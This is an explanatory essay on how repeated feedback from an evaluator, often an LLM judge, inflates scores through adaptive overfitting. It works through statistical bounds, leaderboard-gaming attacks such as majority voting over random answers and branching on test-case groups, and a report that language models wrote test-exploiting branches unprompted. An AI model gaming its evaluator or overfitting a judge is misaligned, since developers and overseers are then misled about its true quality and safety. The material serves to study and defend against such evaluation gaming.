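# How Repeated Feedback from an Evaluator Erodes Its Value as an Independent Check

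## What makes an evaluator an independent check

People who build machine learning systems mostly judge progress by scores. A benchmark, a group of raters or a second model scores what the system produces, and the builders keep the changes that raise the score. The score is an independent check on quality only if earlier scores from the same evaluator have not influenced what is being scored. Once they have, the score can rise without a matching rise in quality. Statisticians have long known this problem as a form of overfitting. Since about 2015, researchers in a branch of theory called adaptive data analysis have studied what analysts can validly learn from data they consult many times. The problem has become more pressing now that language models grade the work of other language models, because a program can run hundreds of rounds of scoring and revision without human supervision.

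### A writer, a grader and three drafts

*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a tutorial for the AI company Anthropic's agent platform, gives a small example. One language model writes a one-page brief on the economics of public fast charging for electric cars in the United States. A fresh copy of the same model then grades the brief against a rubric, a written list of criteria, with seven topics to cover and a check on every citation. If the brief fails any criterion, the writer receives the grader's explanation and revises the brief.

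Nowicki and Bhat capped the loop at five rounds, and the writer needed three. The first draft met five of the seven topic criteria. It gave no figure for demand charges (what a utility bills for peak power draw), and it cited a news article for one company's losses, although the rubric required the company's own annual or quarterly report to the US securities regulator. The second draft met six. The writer had found a document on the regulator's website, but it was a press release. The third draft cited the annual report, and the grader approved it.

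The writer here is the *generator*, meaning the model, agent or person whose outputs are scored and who may change them in response. The grader is the *judge*, or evaluator, meaning whatever does the scoring. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. A *round* is one submission by the generator and one reply from the judge, and *T* is the number of rounds. The second and third drafts were *adaptive*, meaning that the generator chose them in light of earlier replies. The *transcript* is the full list of the judge's replies, and *b* is the number of bits needed to record any transcript that could occur. Three pass-or-fail verdicts would need three bits, three whole-number scores from zero to seven would need nine, and the explanatory paragraphs the grader sent back would need thousands.

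Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the announcement of this feature, stresses that the grader works in its own context window (the text a model has in view), so that the writer's reasoning cannot influence it. This safeguard works in only one direction, because from the second draft on, the brief depends on the grader's verdicts. The revisions in this case look like real improvements, since most readers would rather have the annual report than the press release. But only the first score, five out of seven, shows how well the writer covers such a subject without the grader's help, while the later seven out of seven shows, at least in part, that the writer can follow a list of corrections.

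### Two ways for a score to be wrong

*Target quality*, or *Q*, is what the evaluation exists to measure, such as correctness or the rating that careful human experts would give. For a single brief, any gap between the score and Q lies with the grader and its rubric. Developers more often want a better writer than one better brief, though, and for that they would test the writer on many subjects. The *test sample* is the finite set of *n* test cases on which the judge scores the generator. The *population score*, *S*, is the average score the same judge would give over all cases of the kind from which the sample came. If Ŝ is the average score on the sample, its distance from target quality splits exactly in two:

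Ŝ − Q = (Ŝ − S) + (S − Q)

The difference Ŝ − S is the *sampling error*. It comes from chance in which cases are drawn, and it shrinks as n grows if the generator is independent of the sample. The difference S − Q is the *judge error*, the gap between what this judge rewards on average and what the developers care about. A larger test sample does not reduce it. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes the same distinction for companies that use LLM judges to test product changes: adding tasks reduces the noise from a finite task set, but if the judge is biased, it only makes the biased estimate more precise.

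### What one score guarantees

If a developer fixes a candidate (one version of the generator) before drawing the test sample, the cases are independent random draws, and every score lies between 0 and 1, then the n scores are independent random numbers with expected value S. Some cases will happen to suit the candidate and others will not, but these sampling errors largely cancel when many scores are averaged.

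Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 how fast they cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average misses its expected value by τ or more is at most twice e raised to the power −2nτ²:

Pr( |Ŝ − S| ≥ τ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nτ²)

Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, gives the general form, for sums of variables with any bounded ranges; setting every range to 1 and dividing the sum by n yields the version above. Here τ is the *tolerance*, the largest acceptable gap between the reported score and the true one, which for the moment means S. The *failure probability*, β, is the allowed chance of exceeding that gap. Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for τ gives

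τ = √( ln(2/β) / 2n )

With 1,000 test cases and 95% confidence, β is 0.05, ln 40 is about 3.69, and the square root of 3.69/2,000 is about 0.043. With 95% confidence, then, a candidate that scores 72% on the sample has a population score between 67.7% and 76.3%.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400. The developer doesn't need to know how hard the cases are or what the judge rewards, but the scores must be bounded and independent. For the scores to be independent, the sample must not have influenced the candidate in any way.

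### Candidates fixed in advance and candidates chosen along the way

Testing many candidates on one sample does little harm if the developer lists them all beforehand. Each candidate has a probability of at most 2 exp(−2nτ²) of getting a misleading score, so by the union bound, the probability that at least one of k candidates gets one is at most 2k exp(−2nτ²). Setting this bound equal to β and solving for τ gives τ = √( ln(2k/β) / 2n ). The margin τ grows slowly with k because k appears only inside the logarithm.

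| Candidates fixed in advance | Margin that holds for all of them at once (1,000 cases, 95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 points |

These margins are cautious because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of scores. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated the exact probabilities for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 validation images. They found that at an accuracy of 75.6%, a developer could test 257,397 models fixed in advance and be 95% confident that every score was within one point of the model's true accuracy. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the limit would be about 550 models.

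An evaluator is no longer an independent check once the generator uses the evaluator's earlier scores to choose candidates. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains this failure for holdout sets, which are test data that developers keep apart from the training data. A holdout set gives a valid estimate because the model is independent of it, and a developer who tunes the model on earlier holdout results destroys that independence.

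The loss is easy to miss because Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each candidate considered separately. For any one candidate, few of the possible test samples would give a misleading score. But the misleading samples differ from candidate to candidate, and a generator that reacts to scores from one sample can drift towards a candidate for which that sample gives a misleading score. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the problem persists even when the test set stays hidden, because the developer's choice of model still depends on feedback from it.

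Suppose the judge replies only pass or fail, and the generator reacts to each reply by a fixed rule. There is one possible first candidate, then two possible second candidates (one for each reply), four possible third candidates, and by the tenth round 512. The generator submits only ten candidates, but the union bound has to cover all 1,023 that it might have submitted, because nobody can know before drawing the sample which ten will come up. The bound after ten rounds of pass or fail is therefore about as weak as it would be for 1,000 candidates fixed in advance. The number of possible candidates grows far faster if the judge returns exact scores. On 1,000 pass-or-fail cases, the sample score can take 1,001 values, which allows 1,001 different second candidates and about a million different third ones.

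Mania and colleagues show that for k models chosen independently of the n test cases, the error is of order √(log k / n). A simple adaptive strategy, which selectively combines submissions based on their scores, can raise it to order √(k / n). With 100 models and 1,000 cases, ignoring constants, these errors are about 7 and 32 percentage points. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the same contrast in terms of how much data the evaluator needs. If the evaluator answers with plain sample averages, the test sample has to grow with the logarithm of the number of questions when they are fixed in advance, and in proportion to their number when each can depend on earlier answers. These are worst cases, and ordinary development often does much less damage.

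Adaptive dependence comes from reusing the same test cases, and it is a separate problem from running too many tests. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for AI agents that modify themselves and keep the changes that score well. An agent that takes the best of several candidates in a round tends to take one that got lucky, and an agent that tests in many rounds has more chances to make a mistake. Both would happen even with new test cases every round, and standard corrections for the number of tests deal with them. Those corrections do not remove adaptive dependence, because they assume that the candidates are independent of the data.

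### Selection works on the judge error as well

Holdout theory bounds only sampling error. A generator that keeps whatever scores well will also keep whatever the judge overrates, and a larger test sample does not prevent this.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, supply a formula that makes the point concrete. Suppose the judge marks each answer correct or incorrect, accepts a share *a* of the wrong answers and rejects a share *r* of the right ones. If Q is the share of answers that really are correct, then

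S = (1 − r)Q + a(1 − Q)

In their worked case a is 30% and r is 10%. When half the answers are correct, the population score is 60%, so the judge error is ten points whether the sample has a hundred cases or a million. (Above a true accuracy of 75% the error changes sign and the judge underrates the generator.)

If the generator learns from feedback which kinds of wrong answer get through, so that a rises to 50% while Q stays the same, the population score climbs from 60% to 70%. A fresh test sample would confirm the gain, because the judge does give the new outputs higher marks on average. Even if the revision had cut Q to 45%, the score would still have risen eight points, to 68%. Schultzberg reaches the same conclusion for comparisons between two versions of a product. A judge that is equally accurate on both versions only rescales the measured difference, but one whose accuracy differs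 between them can reverse the sign of that difference.

*Overfitting the judge* is a rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in target quality. It can result from sampling error, judge error or both. New test cases expose the part caused by sampling error. To detect the part caused by judge error, developers need a better measure of Q, usually careful human ratings.

### Where the loop arises

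Public leaderboards are the classic case. Kaggle, a company that hosts data-analysis competitions, scores each entry on a fixed hidden test set, lets entrants resubmit, and then ranks the final entries on a second, unused set. Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2015 that comparing results on the two sets frequently reveals significant overfitting. But Allouah and Duchi cite a later analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary reuse of the test set. So knowing that entrants get repeated feedback isn't enough to tell how much harm it does.

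The charging brief is a case of self-refinement, in which a model rewrites its output in response to a judge's comments. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) describes a similar loop for patent drafts, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes one for tables. In prompt optimization, a program revises the instructions instead of the output, searching for the wording that scores best. The self-modifying agents that Sun and colleagues describe may also change their tools, their code or their training procedure. When developers train a model on judge scores, the scores directly alter the model's parameters, usually over a great many rounds.

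The same applies to safety evaluations that developers consult during development. If a team reruns one test for harmful answers after every change and keeps adjusting the model until it passes, the pass is a result of that repeated adjustment. The test may well have helped the team find faults, but the eventual pass is much weaker evidence for a release decision than a pass on the first attempt.

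Such a team lacks a *reserve evaluation*, meaning test cases, judges or human raters whose verdicts never reach the generator during development. Kaggle's second test set is an example. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that automated revision systems that act on imprecise feedback from a judge can end up worse than if they had changed nothing. It recommends a similar safeguard, in which an instrument outside the revision loop checks the repairs.

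## How a generator can fit the test sample from scores alone

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how easily an analyst can find a relationship in pure noise by using the same data twice. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, then tried to predict one column from the other fifty. He kept only the columns that looked promising and fitted a second model to them on the same 100 rows. The second model appeared to predict the outcome, although no column was actually related to any other. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives an everyday example of this effect, now called Freedman's paradox. A researcher with data on hundreds of foods picks out the ones that correlate with blood pressure, fits a model to those and reports a textbook significance test.

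Freedman ran his simulation ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, ran it 1,000 times, keeping each column whose p-value in the first model was below 0.25. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real relationship.) The average p-value of the whole model fell from 0.50 before the selection to 0.011 after it. About a quarter of the fifty columns, or twelve or thirteen, pass this filter by luck. That many noise columns picked in advance would account for roughly 12.5% of the variation in 100 rows, but the selected columns accounted for 31% on average. The standard test doesn't correct for the selection, so the difference counts as evidence of a real relationship.

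Selection distorts estimates as well as tests. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, ran a smaller version with 40 rows and 20 useless predictors, and used a standard stepwise procedure to choose the model. The 95% confidence intervals for the chosen predictors contained the true value, zero, only 41.9% of the time. Selection also exaggerates real effects. When they gave one predictor a true effect of 0.05, its average estimate in the models that included it was 0.168, because the procedure tended to pick it only when the data overstated its effect.

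Freedman's analyst could see the whole table, but a generator can produce the same effect without seeing any test cases, as long as it receives scores.

### A vote among random answers

Suppose the test sample has 1,000 cases, each with a correct answer of yes or no. The generator submits a list of 1,000 answers, and the judge, which makes no mistakes, returns the percentage that are right. The generator has no information about the subject, so it can only guess on new cases, and its population score is 50%.

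Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how such a generator can still climb a leaderboard:

1. It submits T lists of random answers.
2. It notes which lists score at least half.
3. It discards the others.
4. For each case it takes the majority answer among the lists it kept, and submits the result.

A slightly stronger variant reverses the bad lists instead of discarding them. If a list is right on 48% of the cases, swapping every yes and no makes it right on 52%. The vote then includes all T lists, which also simplifies the arithmetic.

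Take one random list. Its number of right answers behaves like the number of heads in n coin tosses, so its score has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 1.58 percentage points when n is 1,000. After the reversals every list is on the good side of one half. A normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean, so the average list now scores 0.80 × 1.58 = 1.26 points above half. In general, the probability that such a list is right on any given test case is

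p = 1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

which for 1,000 cases is 0.5126. No single list is much use, but the generator has T of them, and their errors are independent because it drew each list separately.

Now consider the vote on one case. The right votes outnumber the wrong ones by T(2p − 1) on average, which is 2.52 votes when T is 100. Chance moves that lead up or down with a standard deviation of about √T, here 10 votes. The average lead is therefore 0.252 standard deviations, and the normal distribution gives a probability of about 60% that the right answer wins. The lead grows in proportion to T and the random spread only in proportion to √T, so their ratio, √(2T/(πn)), grows like the square root of T/n. While the ratio is small, the probability of winning rises above one half by the ratio divided by √(2π), which gives

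expected score of the vote ≈ 1/2 + (1/π)√(T/n)

With T = 100 and n = 1,000, √(T/n) is 0.316, and dividing by π gives 0.10, so the vote scores about 60% on the test sample. On new cases, the generator's answers are random and the test scores carry no information about those cases, so the vote scores 50% and the ten-point difference is entirely sampling error.

Simply picking the best of the hundred lists gains far less. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and 2.5 × 1.58 is just under 4 points, for a score of 54%. The gap widens as T grows:

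| Random lists submitted | Best single list on the sample | Majority vote on the sample | Either one on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 53.1% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 400 | 54.7% | 69.3% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% | 50% |

The hundred random lists are candidates fixed in advance, so the previous section's margin of 6.4 points covers all of them at once, with 95% confidence. Only the last submission is adaptive, and its score is ten points too high, so a single adaptive step is enough to invalidate that guarantee.

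In Blum and Hardt's version, which discards lists that score below half, only about fifty lists vote, and the same calculation gives roughly 57%. They prove that the excess is of order √(T/n) with probability at least two thirds. They also simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The generator did not have to know which 4,000. The final vote had a badly inflated leaderboard score but stayed close to chance on the other 8,000 answers.

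### Why coarser scores do not stop it

If the judge reports exact scores, the generator can cheat more crudely by changing one answer at a time and recording whether the score rises or falls. After 1,001 submissions, this reveals every correct answer in the sample, so the generator can score 100%. Dwork and colleagues point out that, in general, an analyst who receives exact averages can reconstruct the sample in this way with a number of queries proportional to the sample size, even if all of them are fixed beforehand. One further query can then exploit what the analyst has learned.

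Rounding the scores to whole percentage points would block the one-answer-at-a-time method, because on 1,000 cases one answer moves the score by only a tenth of a point. It would hardly affect the vote, which uses only whether each list scored above or below half. Blum and Hardt's proof holds even if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, or about three percentage points for n = 1,000 cases. Kaggle at the time rounded its scores to five decimal places, and by their calculation the vote still works at that precision on any test sample of up to ten billion cases.

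A test sample is harder to overfit when each case has more possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, studied problems with m possible answers instead of two. Their attack has an excess of order √(T/n)/m. They also proved that, up to logarithmic factors and while T is small compared with n/m, no attack can have an excess above the order of √(T/n)/√m. With ten options instead of two, a random list of answers is right less often, and the generator learns less from its score about which answers were right. Many LLM judges return only a pass or fail, but on an open-ended task the generator can't get a pass by reversing a failed answer.

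### A limit on every way of replying

So far the judge has reported the sample average, perhaps rounded. It could instead add random noise to each score or refuse to answer some submissions. Dwork and colleagues proved that a judge that adds suitable noise can accurately answer about n² adaptive questions, far more than one that reports exact averages. Two papers from 2014 show that an efficient judge cannot do much better, however it computes its replies.

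Both papers put the generator's questions in a standard form called the *statistical query*. The generator names a yes-or-no property of a single case, and the right answer is the share of the population that has the property. A benchmark score fits this form because the property can be that the judge passes the candidate's output on that case, which makes the right answer the population score S. The judge can answer only from its n sampled cases, and a reply is accurate if it falls within a fixed tolerance of the right answer.

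*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient judge can stay accurate over somewhat more than n³ adaptive queries, where n is the number of test cases. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) later lowered this limit to about n², which a judge can reach by adding noise to its answers. With 1,000 test cases, n² is a million, but the proofs establish only how the limit grows with n, not its exact value. The Steinke and Ullman result holds even if the judge needs to be accurate on only slightly more than half of the queries.

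The proofs construct a generator that works out which cases are in the test sample and then asks a question to which those cases give a misleading answer. In the simplest version, the population has 2,000n numbered items, and the judge holds n of them. The generator knows the whole population but not which items the judge holds. Each query assigns 0 or 1 to every item, and the judge has to estimate the average.

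The generator finds the judge's items using a fingerprinting code, a tool developed to fight piracy. A film distributor can put a different pattern of watermarks into each customer's copy, so that if a group of customers splice their copies together, the distributor can still trace the result to at least one of them. In the proof, the population items correspond to the customers, and the test sample corresponds to the group of pirates. The judge's replies depend only on the values at its own items, so a run of accurate replies is like a spliced copy. The generator can identify one item in the sample from about n² replies. It then sets that item to 0 in all later queries, so that the item is no longer useful to the judge, and repeats the process.

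Hardt and Ullman's generator repeats this until it has found all but 500 of the sampled items, which takes about n rounds of n² queries each. It then tosses a coin to decide whether to give a 1 to no items or to a random one in 500 of the population, leaving the items it has already found at 0. Even in the second case, there is a fair chance that the 500 remaining sample items all get a 0. The judge then cannot tell the two cases apart, and no single reply is accurate for both.

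Steinke and Ullman save a factor of n by tracing the pirates one after another in a single run. They compare this to a television distributor that watches illegal copies of a series appear episode by episode and cancels each pirate's subscription as soon as it identifies them. About n² queries are enough to expose the entire sample, after which the judge has nothing left to base an accurate reply on.

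### What the proofs assume

The argument fails if the judge can work out a query's values on items outside its sample, since it could then compute the population average directly. Both papers prevent this with encryption. Each item has its own secret key, and the generator encrypts each item's value under that item's key. A judge with n items has n keys, so it can read only n values. This step requires *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

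The use of encryption also limits the result to efficient judges, meaning those whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in n and in the length of a case's description. A judge with unlimited time could break the codes. Dwork and colleagues constructed a very slow method that can answer a number of adaptive queries exponential in n, provided the cases are not too complex. When a case's description runs to about n² bits, unlimited computing power does not help, because the keys can be long enough to be unbreakable. If there are far fewer possible cases than n, the sample represents the population almost perfectly, and the judge can answer every query from it. Hardt and Ullman give genetic studies as an example of real data with very long descriptions and few cases, since these studies often cover hundreds of patients and millions of genome positions for each.

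Hardt and Ullman call a judge *natural* if its replies depend only on the query's values on the sampled cases. A script that averages scores over a test set is natural, even if it adds noise or rounds the result. Against natural judges, which include most benchmarks, the attack needs no encryption and works however much computing power the judge has.

The assumption that the generator knows the population is harder to accept. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023) observe in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* that an analyst who knows the whole population would have little reason to ask a judge who has only a sample of it. They therefore use one algorithm to choose the population and draw the sample, and another, which receives no information from the first, to ask the questions. The limit of order n² still holds, but it now depends on public-key cryptography, in which anyone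 can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Every case in their population contains the same public key, so the generator can ask for it one bit at a time and then run the earlier attack.

Nissim and colleagues also showed that any attack of this kind must use public-key cryptography, so none can defeat a judge with unlimited computing power when neither side knows the population in advance. This answers the objection about the generator's knowledge, at least for efficient judges, but the suspicion that the example is contrived remains, because real test cases do not contain encryption keys.

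### Determined and ordinary generators

These are all worst-case results. They show that a generator trying to expose the test sample can do so, but they don't estimate how often a generator trying to do the task well will also expose it.

A generator can fit the test sample without any bad intent. Dwork and colleagues describe an analyst who follows a seemingly sensible procedure, checking whether the average of each of d attributes in the data is positive or negative and combining all the attributes into one model with the matching signs. If the attributes are pure noise, the model's average score on the data is √(2/π) × √(d/n), when its true value is zero. With 100 attributes and 1,000 rows, that is 0.252, the same as in the vote above and for the same reason. A program that tries a hundred small changes to a prompt, keeps every change that happened to raise the score and applies them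 all together runs a similar risk if the changes are worthless and their accidental gains on the sample add up.

Most developers do not work this way. They start from candidates that are already much better than chance, and successive versions tend to resemble each other. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is also sometimes mild because an analyst consults the test score only to see whether the latest version clearly beats the previous best. Such an analyst is in effect following the rule of Blum and Hardt's own leaderboard, the Ladder, which reveals very little. The Kaggle analysis mentioned earlier, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, is consistent with mild overfitting, and Feldman and colleagues saw little concrete evidence of significant overfitting in popular benchmarks with many answer classes. The √(T/n) formula therefore poorly predicts how much a typical leaderboard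 score is inflated. It is more useful for judging how far a developer can trust a score when nobody knows how the generator used the earlier ones.

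## How many rounds a test sample can support

The attacks show how far an adversarial generator can inflate a score. A developer who relies on a score needs a limit on inflation that holds for every generator, because nobody can check how a language model used each reply. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews the idea behind such limits, which is that the less information the earlier stages of an analysis reveal about the data, the less bias they can introduce into the later ones. Counting the possible transcripts is the crudest way to measure that information, but also the easiest, because it requires no knowledge of the generator or the test cases.

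### A tree of possible replies

The method used earlier to count 1,023 possible candidates over ten pass-or-fail rounds works for any kind of reply. Assume again that the generator follows a fixed rule. Its possible submissions then form a tree that is set before anyone draws the test sample. The first submission is the root, and each submission has one branch for each reply the judge could give, leading to the generator's next submission.

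During the run, the replies determine one path through this tree. The path depends on the sample but the tree does not, so every candidate in the tree is fixed in advance and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. If the generator also makes random choices, each possible outcome of those choices gives its own tree. The argument works for each of these trees as long as the random choices are independent of the sample.

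The rest is counting. If b bits are enough to record any possible transcript, there are at most 2^b transcripts, and so at most 2^b candidates that the generator could build after the final reply. Each level of the tree has at least twice as many candidates as the level before it, so the whole tree has fewer than 2^(b+1). For any one of them, the probability that its sample score exceeds its population score by τ or more is at most exp(−2nτ²). (This is Hoeffding's inequality for errors in one direction, which lacks the factor of 2.) By the union bound, the probability that this happens anywhere in the tree is at most 2^(b+1) exp(−2nτ²). Setting that equal to β and solving for τ gives the *description-length bound*:

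τ = √( ((b + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2n )

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − β, no candidate in the run has a sample score more than τ too high, whatever the generator's strategy or intentions. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives a version that limits errors in both directions. For the final candidate alone, it gives the same formula for τ, since there are at most 2^b possible final candidates and each one's score can be too high or too low. When b is zero, the formula reduces to the margin for a single score, which is 4.3 points with 1,000 cases and 95% confidence.

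Dwork and colleagues first made this argument, and they made it for any kind of analysis. If an error has probability β on fresh data, the probability of that error after b bits of replies from the same data is at most 2^b times β. A researcher who would accept a p-value of 0.05 on fresh data would have to require about 0.00005 after ten yes-or-no replies.

### From bits to rounds

Solving the formula for b shows how much the judge can tell the generator:

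b = (2nτ² − ln(1/β)) / ln 2 − 1

With 1,000 test cases, a tolerance of ten percentage points and a failure probability of 5%, 2nτ² is 20 and ln(1/0.05) is about 3, which leaves 17. Dividing by 0.693 and subtracting 1 gives a budget of about 23.5 bits. Telling the developer whether a candidate is "better" or "worse" than a reference takes one bit, so the budget allows 23 rounds. A score from 1 to 5 takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits, which allows ten rounds.

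Written comments use up the budget far faster. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can carry 15.6 bits, so a 100-token critique can carry about 1,560 bits. One such critique requires about 54,000 cases, so 1,000 cases do not cover even one round. Ten critiques require about 540,000 cases.

| Judge's reply in each round | Bits | 1,000 cases, 10 points | 1,000 cases, 5 points | 10,000 cases, 10 points | 10,000 cases, 5 points |
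|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 1 | 23 rounds | 1 | 283 | 66 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 10 | 0 | 121 | 28 |
| Whole percentage from 0 to 100 | 6.66 | 3 | 0 | 42 | 10 |
| Critique of 100 tokens | 1,560 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(All entries are for a failure probability of 5%.)

A sample of 1,000 cases can support almost no feedback at a tolerance of five points, because a single score already has a margin of 4.3 points. Beyond the cases needed for a single score, each bit of feedback requires ln 2/(2τ²) more cases, or about 35 at a tolerance of ten points, 139 at five points and 3,466 at one point. Lowering the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% requires relatively few additional cases, fewer than six bits of feedback would.

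Many automated searches run far more rounds than their test samples can support. Gallego calculated that a ten-round search with full-precision feedback would need about 67,000 test cases for a tolerance of ten points. The actual search used three test cases.

The budget covers everything the generator receives that depends on the sample, including error messages, lists of failed cases and a decision to end the run early. Scores that the judge records but never passes on do not count toward it. But if developers read those scores between rounds and adjust the prompt, they are part of the generator, and whatever they read counts too.

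### Replies that cost less than they seem to

The bound depends on the number of possible transcripts, and a developer can often reduce that number without running fewer rounds. Suppose a program scores 100 variants of a prompt in each round and reports only the best one to the generator. There are 100 possible replies, so each round adds 6.6 bits to the transcript. Reporting all 100 scores would add hundreds of bits.

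Replies also cost less if nearly all of them are the same. Dwork and colleagues use this in a procedure called SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about a holdout set and stops once a set number of answers have reported a failure. With 10,000 cases and a tolerance of ten points, the judge can give 283 unrestricted pass-or-fail replies. If it stops after the fiftieth failure, it can give 1,000, because there are only about 2^282 ways to place up to 50 failures among 1,000 replies. (This count covers the final candidate but not every candidate along the way.)

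Bertran and colleagues apply the same idea to a judge that reports only whether a submission beats the best so far. With 5,000 cases, 50 rounds and at most seven improvements, the margin for the seventh improvement is 4.7 points. With no limit on improvements, the margin after 50 one-bit replies would be 6.2 points.

The restriction can also come after the feedback. Suppose one generator explores with unlimited feedback, then writes a short message to a second generator that has seen none of it. The second generator's work can depend on the sample only through that message. Bertran and colleagues tried this with research agents. For a message of up to 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, their bound requires about 18,000 cases at a tolerance of ten points, however long the exploration lasted. The guarantee applies only to the second generator's result.

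They also point out that counting every possible string of tokens overstates how much information a message is likely to carry, since most strings are gibberish. A refined analysis could count the bits in each message according to how improbable it is under a language model chosen in advance, although how to construct a suitable model remains an open question. This would help only to a limited extent with critiques. Even if every token were predictable enough to contribute only one bit, a 100-token critique would contribute 100 bits, which requires about 3,650 cases at a tolerance of ten points.

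### How close an attack can come

For one-bit replies, the bound that covers every generator is fairly tight. The vote among random answers uses only one bit from each list, which records whether the list scored above or below half. With 100 lists and 1,000 cases, the vote's score is about ten points too high on average, while the description-length bound for 100 bits is 19 points. For a tolerance of ten points, the true limit against a worst-case generator is therefore at least 23 rounds and fewer than 100. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) gives a similar rate for rounded sample averages, with an error after k questions of at most order √(k/n), however many rounds of adaptive choice they involve.

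The vote requires a generator that submits a separate answer for every case. A generator that submits programs or prompts usually can't do that, and Gallego describes an attack better suited to it. Suppose the test cases fall into m equally common groups, and a program can recognise which group a case belongs to. The generator can write programs that do better than a reference program on some groups, by an amount d, and worse by the same amount on others. The attack then has four steps:

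1. The generator arranges the groups in pairs.
2. For each pair, it submits a program that gains d on the first group, loses d on the second and otherwise matches the reference.
3. The judge replies whether this program scores better or worse than the reference, which reveals which of the two groups has more cases in the sample.
4. After m/2 such replies, the generator submits a program that gains d on the more numerous group of every pair and loses d on the other.

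Because the groups are equally common in the population, the gains and losses cancel, and the final program's population score equals the reference's. It scores higher on the sample because it does well on the groups that happen to be overrepresented there. Gallego proves that the expected excess is at least (d/8)√(m/n) whenever m is at most a quarter of n. In simulations it was about 0.56 d√(m/n), more than four times this bound.

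With 48 test cases in 12 groups, for example, the attack takes six one-bit replies. If d is half the scoring range, the proof guarantees an average excess of about three points, and the simulated excess was 14. Both the excess and the description-length bound grow with the square root of the ratio of replies to n, so a better analysis could tighten the bound by at most a constant factor for generators of this kind.

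The attack requires that programs be able to tell groups of cases apart and behave differently on each, a property Gallego calls richness. Programs often can do this because they receive the problem's size or other settings as inputs and can branch on them. In Gallego's experiments, language models wrote such branches without any instruction to exploit the test.

Test designers can make recognition harder by varying the cases along a dimension with many possible values. Gallego compares two ways to vary a cryptographic test. One varies the modulus, the number that fixes the arithmetic. Only a handful of standard moduli are in common use, so a program can have a branch for each. The other varies the problem size over about 100,000 values, and no program can list more than a small fraction of them. With 2,048 cases and 128 groups or listed values, the attack on the modulus gained about 0.14d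 in simulation, while no strategy based on listing sizes can gain more than about 0.018d.

This protection fails if a program sorts cases by range instead of by exact value. In another simulation, with 25,600 equally likely values, an attack that grouped neighbouring values gained nearly fifty times as much as one that named values individually. A developer would therefore have to rule out every useful way of sorting the cases, which is much harder than hiding their exact values.

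Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that a generator with unlimited computing power can force any judge that adds no random noise into an error of more than ten points within about n log n yes-or-no questions. The generator lists every sample the judge might hold. In each round it asks a question for which any accurate answer rules out a substantial share of the list, until it has identified the sample and can overfit it. The number of rounds in the table above grows in proportion to n, which is already close to the best possible growth for a judge without noise.

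Cohen and colleagues also show that a judge with r random bits fails after about n log n + r questions, so it needs many random bits to reach the limit of about n². If the generator has limited computing power, the judge needs no outside source of randomness, because it can use the sample to produce numbers that look random.

### What a reply reveals

Description length measures how much information a reply could carry, but the reply may reveal far less about the sample. If every candidate is much better than the reference, the judge will almost certainly reply "better" whichever cases it drew, so the generator learns almost nothing about the sample from the reply.

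*Mutual information* takes this into account. The mutual information between the sample and the transcript is the average number of bits by which the transcript reduces uncertainty about the sample. It can never exceed b. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove that for scores between 0 and 1, the average sampling error of the final candidate is at most

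√( I ln 2 / 2n )

where I is the mutual information in bits. Suppose the judge gives 100 one-bit replies on 1,000 cases, and each reply is 99% predictable from the earlier ones. A reply like that reveals at most 0.081 bits, so the whole transcript reveals at most about 8. The limit on the average error falls from 18.6 points, for 100 fully informative bits, to 5.3.

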